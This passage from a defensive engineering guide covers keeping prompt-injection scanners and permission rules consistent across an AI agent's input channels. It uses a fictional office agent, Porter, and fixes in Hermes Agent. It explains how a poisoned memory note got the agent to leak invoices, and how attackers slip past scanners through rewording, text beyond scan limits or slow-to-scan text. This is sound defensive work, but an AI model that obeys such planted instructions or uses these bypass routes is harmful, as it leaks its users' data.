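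A team that has neither scanners nor permission limits should start with permissions, because one rule about outgoing mail covers every input channel and doesn't depend on how an attack is worded. For a team that already has scanners on most channels, copying the existing rules to a weak channel may take an afternoon, whereas separating planning from reading could mean rebuilding the agent.

Large developers combine the two approaches. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes an agent that runs in an isolated virtual machine. Classifiers scan web pages, emails and files before the planning model receives them. Because no detector catches every injection, according to Google, fixed rules outside the model also limit which links the agent can open. The agent must ask the user before taking high-impact actions.

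Porter's developers keep all their scanners and add one permission rule. Porter may now send an invoice only to the company that issued it or to the firm's own staff, unless a person approves another recipient. The developers choose this rule because it would have stopped both leaks, whatever the note in memory contained. In its first week, the rule triggers four approval requests, all for invoices that staff wanted to send to the firm's accountants, so the developers add the accountants to the allowed recipients.

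## Keeping the rules aligned as the agent changes

Porter's scanners are consistent today, but the developers edit two or three rules in a typical month and add a channel or install a new classifier every few months. Any of these changes can result in a partial fix that covers only some channels. The risk depends on whether each channel has its own scanner, all channels call one library of rules, or all text passes through one gateway.

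### Three ways to arrange the rules

If each channel has its own scanner, the developers keep a master list of rules and copy every change into each scanner by hand. Porter has 20 rules and 13 channels besides the system prompt, so they may have up to 260 entries to keep consistent. But each team can release its scanner when it likes, and a mistake in one copy affects only one channel. If someone forgets to copy a change, the sign is that two channels give different verdicts on the same text.

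*Untrusted Input Threat Scan Reference* is a single document of rules shared by a collection of skills. Any skill that handles outside text must first convert the text to a standard form, then run a scanning step that refers to the document. Each skill's author still has to remember to add that step.

With a shared library, each channel's code passes its text to the same function. Porter's developers would maintain 20 rules and 13 calls, or 33 items instead of 260. This approach fails when a channel doesn't call the library, calls it with the wrong settings or runs an old version, as Porter's handbook indexer did.

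*fix(workspace): wrap delegate_task return with sanitize_a2a_result* (core-lead, 2026) describes a missing call in another agent project. The project already had a shared, tested function for cleaning messages from other agents, but the code that returned the result of a delegated task didn't use it. The signs that checks are inconsistent are text in the model's request that has no entry in the scan log, and two library versions in the log on the same day.

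A gateway is a single point that all text must pass through just before it reaches the model. *prisma airs prompt scan* describes a similar design, in which a plugin for the agent OpenClaw sends the full conversation to an outside service, Prisma AIRS, to be scanned before OpenClaw builds the prompt. A gateway would have covered Porter's voicemail from the first day, because it doesn't need a list of channels.

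The gateway needs labels showing where each piece of text came from, or it can't distinguish the office manager's standing instructions from a stranger's. Its check also comes too late to stop Porter from saving a harmful note, and it scans the same text repeatedly. If Marta's request starts with 8,000 tokens and each of three tool results adds 2,000, the four requests to the model contain 8,000 + 10,000 + 12,000 + 14,000 = 44,000 tokens, of which only 14,000 are distinct. The gateway can avoid most of the repeated scanning by caching its results for each piece of text.

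A gateway fails when some code, such as the summariser, sends a request directly to the model. When this happens, the model provider's bill lists more requests than the gateway logged. If the gateway itself breaks, every channel stops at once, so the failure is easy to notice.

Adding a gateway to an existing agent can take a lot of work. Adversa AI's *Hermes Agent Security Risks* argues that Hermes has no single chokepoint a defender can rely on, because messages, web content and skills all share one context and the same authority to act. Adversa AI sells agent security, so it has an interest in finding problems, but Hermes does add text to its requests in several places.

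Porter's developers choose a shared library and call it from add_input, which incoming text already has to pass through. That gives them much of the benefit of a gateway. They keep separate calls to it for saving notes and installing skills, which happen before the text reaches the context window. The team that maintains the skill scanner will install the library as a package.

### How Hermes Agent moved to a shared library

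Nous Research did the same in version 0.15.0 of Hermes, which fixed three of the five gaps in the CVE records. The library replaced the separate lists for context files and memory that Miggo describes. According to Nous Research's *NousResearch/hermes-agent v2026.5.28* (2026), the library came with about 15 new patterns aimed at attacks that give a remote attacker control of an agent.

The shared library holds the patterns, normalises the text, looks for invisible characters and does the matching, so a scanner needs to supply only the text and one of the three scopes. The developers grouped the patterns by type of attack instead of by the file that uses them, and gave each pattern an identifier.

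The skill scanner still had its own list in the July 2026 copy of the code, and some of this separation is justified. Skills contain scripts, so *Skills Guard* has rules about deleting files, mining cryptocurrency and opening network connections, most of which would be little use for checking a memory note. Each rule also has a severity, which the scanner needs to reach a verdict. For example, one critical match makes the whole skill "dangerous".

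But the two lists also shared many injection rules, and the developers' comments show that they kept parts of the code matching by hand. One comment describes the library's list of invisible characters as aligned with the skill scanner's, and in July both contained the same 17 characters. According to another comment, the library's handling of reworded phrases mirrors an earlier fix to the skill scanner. Two functions calculate the hash that shows whether a skill has changed, one for files on disk and one for a package in memory. According to a third comment, any change to the method "MUST land in both places at once".

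Other details had already diverged. The rule about the folder that holds login keys was called ssh_access in the library and ssh_dir_access in the skill scanner, so a search of the logs for one would miss the other. The skill scanner's rule about reading password files exempted commands that write such a file, because setup instructions often ask users to save their own keys. The library's version had no such exemption, which shows that a correction for false alarms can also be made in one copy of a rule and missed in another.

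A comment works only if the next developer reads it. Where two lists have to be identical, one file can import the list from the other. If that isn't possible, a test can compare them:

```
def test_hidden_characters_match():
    assert skill_scanner.HIDDEN == library.HIDDEN
```

Hermes has changed a lot since July. Nous Research's documentation from November describes a narrower version of the rule about text that asks the model to translate something and then run it. This version doesn't connect the two verbs when they appear in unrelated parts of a sentence. Releasebot lists a test build from the same month. Reading the current code would show whether the skill scanner still has its own list.

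### What can go wrong with shared rules

A wording that gets past a shared library will probably work on all 13 channels, whereas an attacker who gets a wording past a separate mail scanner still has to try it on the other scanners. Porter's developers therefore keep the classifier as a second check on memory and skills, where text lasts longest.

One bad rule can also cause problems on every channel. Suppose a developer adds a rule to catch requests to change a supplier's bank details, a common fraud. The rule raises one false alarm in 10,000 messages on archived email, so the developer turns it on for every channel. It then blocks the staff handbook's page on how to change those details, and Porter can no longer answer questions about the procedure. The pattern for "praxis" in Hermes was a similar mistake.

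The third risk is a slow pattern. Many pattern engines try possibilities one after another. For example, a pattern might look for one or more groups of the letter a, followed by a b. There are 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> ways to divide a run of *n* a's into groups, and if no b follows, some engines try all of them before the match fails. For 30 letters that means about 537 million attempts, which take about 5 seconds at 100 million attempts a second. For 40 letters it takes about an hour and a half. If the scanner runs inside the agent's own process, one email containing such a run could stall Porter for the whole firm.

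Developers can avoid slow matching by using an engine that guarantees matching time proportional to the length of the text, although such engines don't support every kind of pattern. They can also limit repetition within a pattern, which makes it faster but narrows what it matches. Porter's developers limit repetition where they can and add a timing test for each rule.

They also set a time limit, which can be generous because ordinary checks are fast. CodSpeed, a service that measures how code changes affect speed, measured another agent's function for cleaning tool results at 1.5 milliseconds for an input of size 100,000. At that speed, Porter's 10,000 tool results a day would take 15 seconds. A limit of 100 milliseconds is more than 60 times the normal time, so it should stop only faulty patterns and very unusual text. The scanner runs in a separate process because a program often can't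 interrupt a match.

Any limit on scanning reduces coverage. If a scanner reads only the start of a document, as Porter's summary scanner once did, an attacker who knows the limit will put malicious text further down. Porter's library instead divides a 300,000-character document into 30 overlapping segments and allows 100 milliseconds for each, so the full scan takes at most 3 seconds. If one segment runs out of time, Porter withholds it, notifies the user and gives the model the other 29, so the user loses about 3% of the document. If Porter let the segment through, an attacker could bypass the scan just by writing text that is slow to scan.

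### Releasing a rule in stages and undoing it

The developers could have caught the problem with the handbook by releasing the rule about bank details in stages. They now start each new rule in log-only mode on every channel where it will run. Next they let it block or ask on one channel, and a week later on the rest. Underdown (2026) describes a Hermes plugin with a similarly cautious default. It warns about dangerous code but blocks it only if the user turns blocking on.

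How long a rule should stay in log-only mode depends on the channel. If it raises no false alarms on a day's 10,000 tool results, its false-alarm rate is probably below 0.03%, by the same calculation as for missed attacks. Porter saves only about 140 notes a week to memory, so a week without false alarms on those notes means only that the rate is probably below 2.1%. The developers can get a better estimate sooner by running the rule on notes that Porter has already saved.

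A rule in log-only mode doesn't stop anything, so if the developers write a rule in response to an attack in progress, they have it block immediately on the channel under attack and only log on the others. They record the other channels as declared differences with an expiry date, so that the rule isn't left in log-only mode there indefinitely.

They also prepare for undoing a release. According to Nous Research, Hermes installs optional software by preparing a complete new version alongside the old one and checking it before switching over. If the check fails, the old version stays in use. The same method would suit a set of rules. Porter keeps the last three versions of its library in this way, and the developers can return to an earlier one with a single setting.

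Developers can turn off one faulty rule on one channel rather than go back to an earlier library, which would also undo every good change in the release. They then let through the harmless items that the rule had held. After correcting the rule, they use it to check whatever arrived while it was off.

A change to the rules doesn't always take effect immediately. In Hermes, an edit to the user's list of forbidden commands applies right away, but the program reads the list of permanently approved commands only when it starts. Nous Research advises users who remove an approval for safety reasons to restart the program. Porter's developers likewise have to restart any process that loaded the old rules, and they use the version numbers in the log to find processes they missed.

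### A record for each rule

Every rule in Porter's library has a record in the same file as its pattern, so a developer who changes one sees the other. This is the record for the rule about financial records:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | FIN-03 |
| Purpose | Find standing instructions to send financial records to an outside address |
| Owner | Mail team |
| Version | 4, first released in library version 43 |
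| Channels | All scanned channels except typed prompts, the context file and scheduled prompts that staff wrote |
| Tests | Five stand-ins, 10,000 archived emails, the staff handbook and a timing test |
| Exceptions | The skill scanner keeps version 3 until the other team's next release; expires on Monday |

A rule's identifier stays the same when its wording changes, and the developers never reuse it, so an old log entry always refers to the same rule. Hermes similarly gives each warning about a compromised software package a permanent identifier, and it saves a user's acknowledgement of a warning across restarts. Nous Research keeps old warnings in the catalogue because someone may still install a bad version from a private copy.

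A rule's owner answers questions about its false alarms and decides whether it is still worth running. At Porter's firm, owners can't approve their own changes. The reviewer comes from a team whose channel the change affects, because someone on that team is more likely to know about something like the page on bank details. In core-lead's project too, whoever wrote a fix needed someone else to merge it.

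A test checks that the list of channels matches the policy table. When an exception expires, its owner can extend it only by writing a new reason. After three extensions, the exception is probably permanent, and the owner should move it to the policy table as a declared difference.

Tools can enforce part of the procedure. *ctxsentry*, a scanner for context files, has one command that lists every rule and another that scores its detectors on labelled text. It can also fail an automated build when it finds something serious. Porter's build rejects any rule whose record has an empty field.

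For each change, the owner updates the pattern and the record together and runs the tests, including the parity test on every affected channel. A reviewer approves the change, and the rule goes through its stages. The last step is to apply the rule to text that Porter stored before the rule existed.

### Rescanning stored text

Suppose Porter's memory contains 4,000 notes when the developers release version 4 of FIN-03. If the new version runs only when Porter saves a note, those 4,000 will have been checked only against the old rules. At 20 new notes a day, Porter will have 4,600 notes after a month, and the new version will have checked only 13% of them. The developers may believe they have closed the gap, while a note that the old rules missed in March still loads every morning.

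Hermes scans its memory files each time it loads them, as the code in *Memory Tool Module* shows, so a new rule applies to old notes from the start of the next session. The repeated scans take very little time because the two files are small.

Porter also scans notes when it loads them, but it loads only the notes of the person it is working for, so the notes of someone on leave might not be scanned for months. The scan at loading would still keep a harmful note from the model, but the developers want to find it sooner, while they can still trace who sent the text and what else that person sent. So they rescan the whole store after each change.

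Text patterns take 1.5 milliseconds a note, so they can check all 4,000 notes in 6 seconds. A language model that takes 2 seconds a note would need a little over two hours. If the new rule flags 0.5% of harmless notes, it will raise about 20 false alarms, and Porter can check those notes with the people whose conversations led to them.

To avoid repeating work, Porter stores each note with a hash of its text, the library version that last checked it and the verdict. If the text is unchanged, Porter only has to run rules newer than that version. If the normalisation changes or there is a new classifier, Porter has to run all the rules again, because any of them may give a new verdict.

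Some tools, such as *ctxsentry*, can save time by scanning only the files that differ from an earlier version of the project. But when someone edits the rules, every file needs a new scan, including the unchanged ones.

Besides memory, the new rule has to run on scheduled prompts, installed skills and the handbook's index. The archive of earlier conversations is much larger, with about 3.65 million tool results from the past year. Patterns could check all of them in an hour and a half, but the language model would need 84 days. Porter therefore runs the patterns overnight and uses the model only on old messages that a search returns.

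When a rescan finds a harmful note, Porter withholds it from the model but keeps the original for the investigation. The developers then look at every session that loaded the note, because Porter may have repeated the note's instruction in a newer note or a scheduled prompt, in words that the rule doesn't match.

### Logging so that disagreements show

Parity tests use texts that the developers chose, whereas a log can show that two channels disagreed about a real one. Each time Porter scans something, it logs the time, the channel, a fingerprint of the text, the library version, any rules that matched, any classifier score, the response and whether the scan finished. These are two entries from the same week:

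```
channel              text   library   match    response   scan
mail search          7f3a   43        FIN-03   logged     finished
old conversations    7f3a   42        none     none       finished
```

The fingerprints match, so the text was the same, but only one channel flagged it. A nightly program searches for such pairs and removes those that a declared difference explains. In this case, the version numbers also show that the channels disagreed because the process that searches old conversations was still running library version 42.

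Porter calculates the fingerprint after normalisation, so an email and a PDF with the same wording match. All channels use one function for this, since two slightly different ones would give the same text different fingerprints and hide the disagreement. The fingerprint also depends on a secret key. Without one, someone who stole the log could guess a short text, calculate its fingerprint and check whether Porter had received it. The method can't match text the model has reworded, so it wouldn't have connected the supplier's email with Porter's note about it.

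The nightly program also looks for missing entries by comparing the number of texts added to the context window with the number of finished scans on each channel. It reports timeouts and errors separately, because a scanner that fails on a tenth of its input may otherwise seem to flag unusually few texts.

The more often a channel normally raises alarms, the sooner its silence suggests a fault. If alarms are independent and average *a* a day, the chance of *d* days without one is *e*<sup>−*ad*</sup>. Porter's tool results produce about 50 alarms a day, so a single day without any almost certainly means that something has broken. Memory produces about one a day, so even when nothing is broken, the chance of no alarms is 5% over three days and 0.1% over seven. For channels with fewer alarms, the developers send a harmless test input every night and check that it appears in the log.

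The log is useful only if somebody reads it. When Hermes withholds a note from memory, it logs a warning with the rule's identifier. Under Nous Research's policy, operators should review the skill scanner's reports and a log of installations. At Porter's firm, the nightly program sends each disagreement to the rule's owner, so nobody has to look through the whole log.

### When a supplier runs one of the scanners

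If Porter's firm buys a mail scanner from a security company, the developers can no longer read the scanner's rules or decide when they change. They have to use its results to keep it consistent with their other checks.

Developers begin by matching the supplier's categories to their own rules, because the names alone can mislead. The directory skills.sh publishes security reports on agent skills. One report uses numbered codes and rates a skill's exposure to outside text as a medium risk, though the same entry contains the words "high risk" and a score of 1.00. Another skills.sh report, *Security Audit* (2026), covers a different skill and uses no codes. It describes where outside text enters, whether anything marks that text as data, and what the skill can do, and it rates the skill safe. A developer who received both kinds of report would have to work out which entries correspond before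 comparing them.

Responses to a verdict need to match as well. When Prisma AIRS returns the verdict "block", the OpenClaw plugin leaves the conversation in place and adds a critical warning to the system prompt, whereas in Porter's policy "block" means that none of the text reaches the model. *prisma airs context* lists the instruction that the model receives for each category. For an attempt to manipulate the agent, the instruction forbids any tool calls, and for a failed scan, it calls for extreme caution. The companion plugin adds a warning after a failed scan only if the operator has configured it to.

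Porter's developers then send their 100 stand-ins through the new mail scanner. It flags all five wordings for 16 of the 20 rules and none for the other four, which include the three about standing instructions on mail. The supplier has no reason to consider such instructions harmful, since most of its customers allow them. The developers therefore keep checking mail against those four rules from their own library. If the supplier's scanner flags 0.5% of harmless emails and the four rules flag 0.2%, the two together flag at most 0.7%.

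The supplier may change its scanner without telling anyone, so the developers repeat the test every night and log the supplier's version number if the service provides one. A contract can require notice of changes, but the nightly test also reveals changes the supplier considered too minor to report. The firm also has to decide whether it may send its email to another company.

Borrowed rules are easier to manage when the developers keep their own copy. The plugin that Underdown describes uses 25 rules from a similar plugin for Anthropic's Claude Code. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent security-guidance plugin* records the exact version copied, from 26 May 2026, and states that the rules are unchanged. The developers keep their own code in separate files. When Anthropic updates its rules, they can compare the two versions directly and decide which changes to take.

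The developers should also plan for the end of their contract with the scanner's supplier. Hermes used to include an outside scanner called tirith for shell commands. Nous Research has removed it, and according to the documentation, upgrading deletes the old settings and enables no replacement. Porter's developers keep the rules that the supplier's scanner covers in their own library, but switch them off for mail. If the supplier shuts down its service, they can switch those rules back on for mail the same day.
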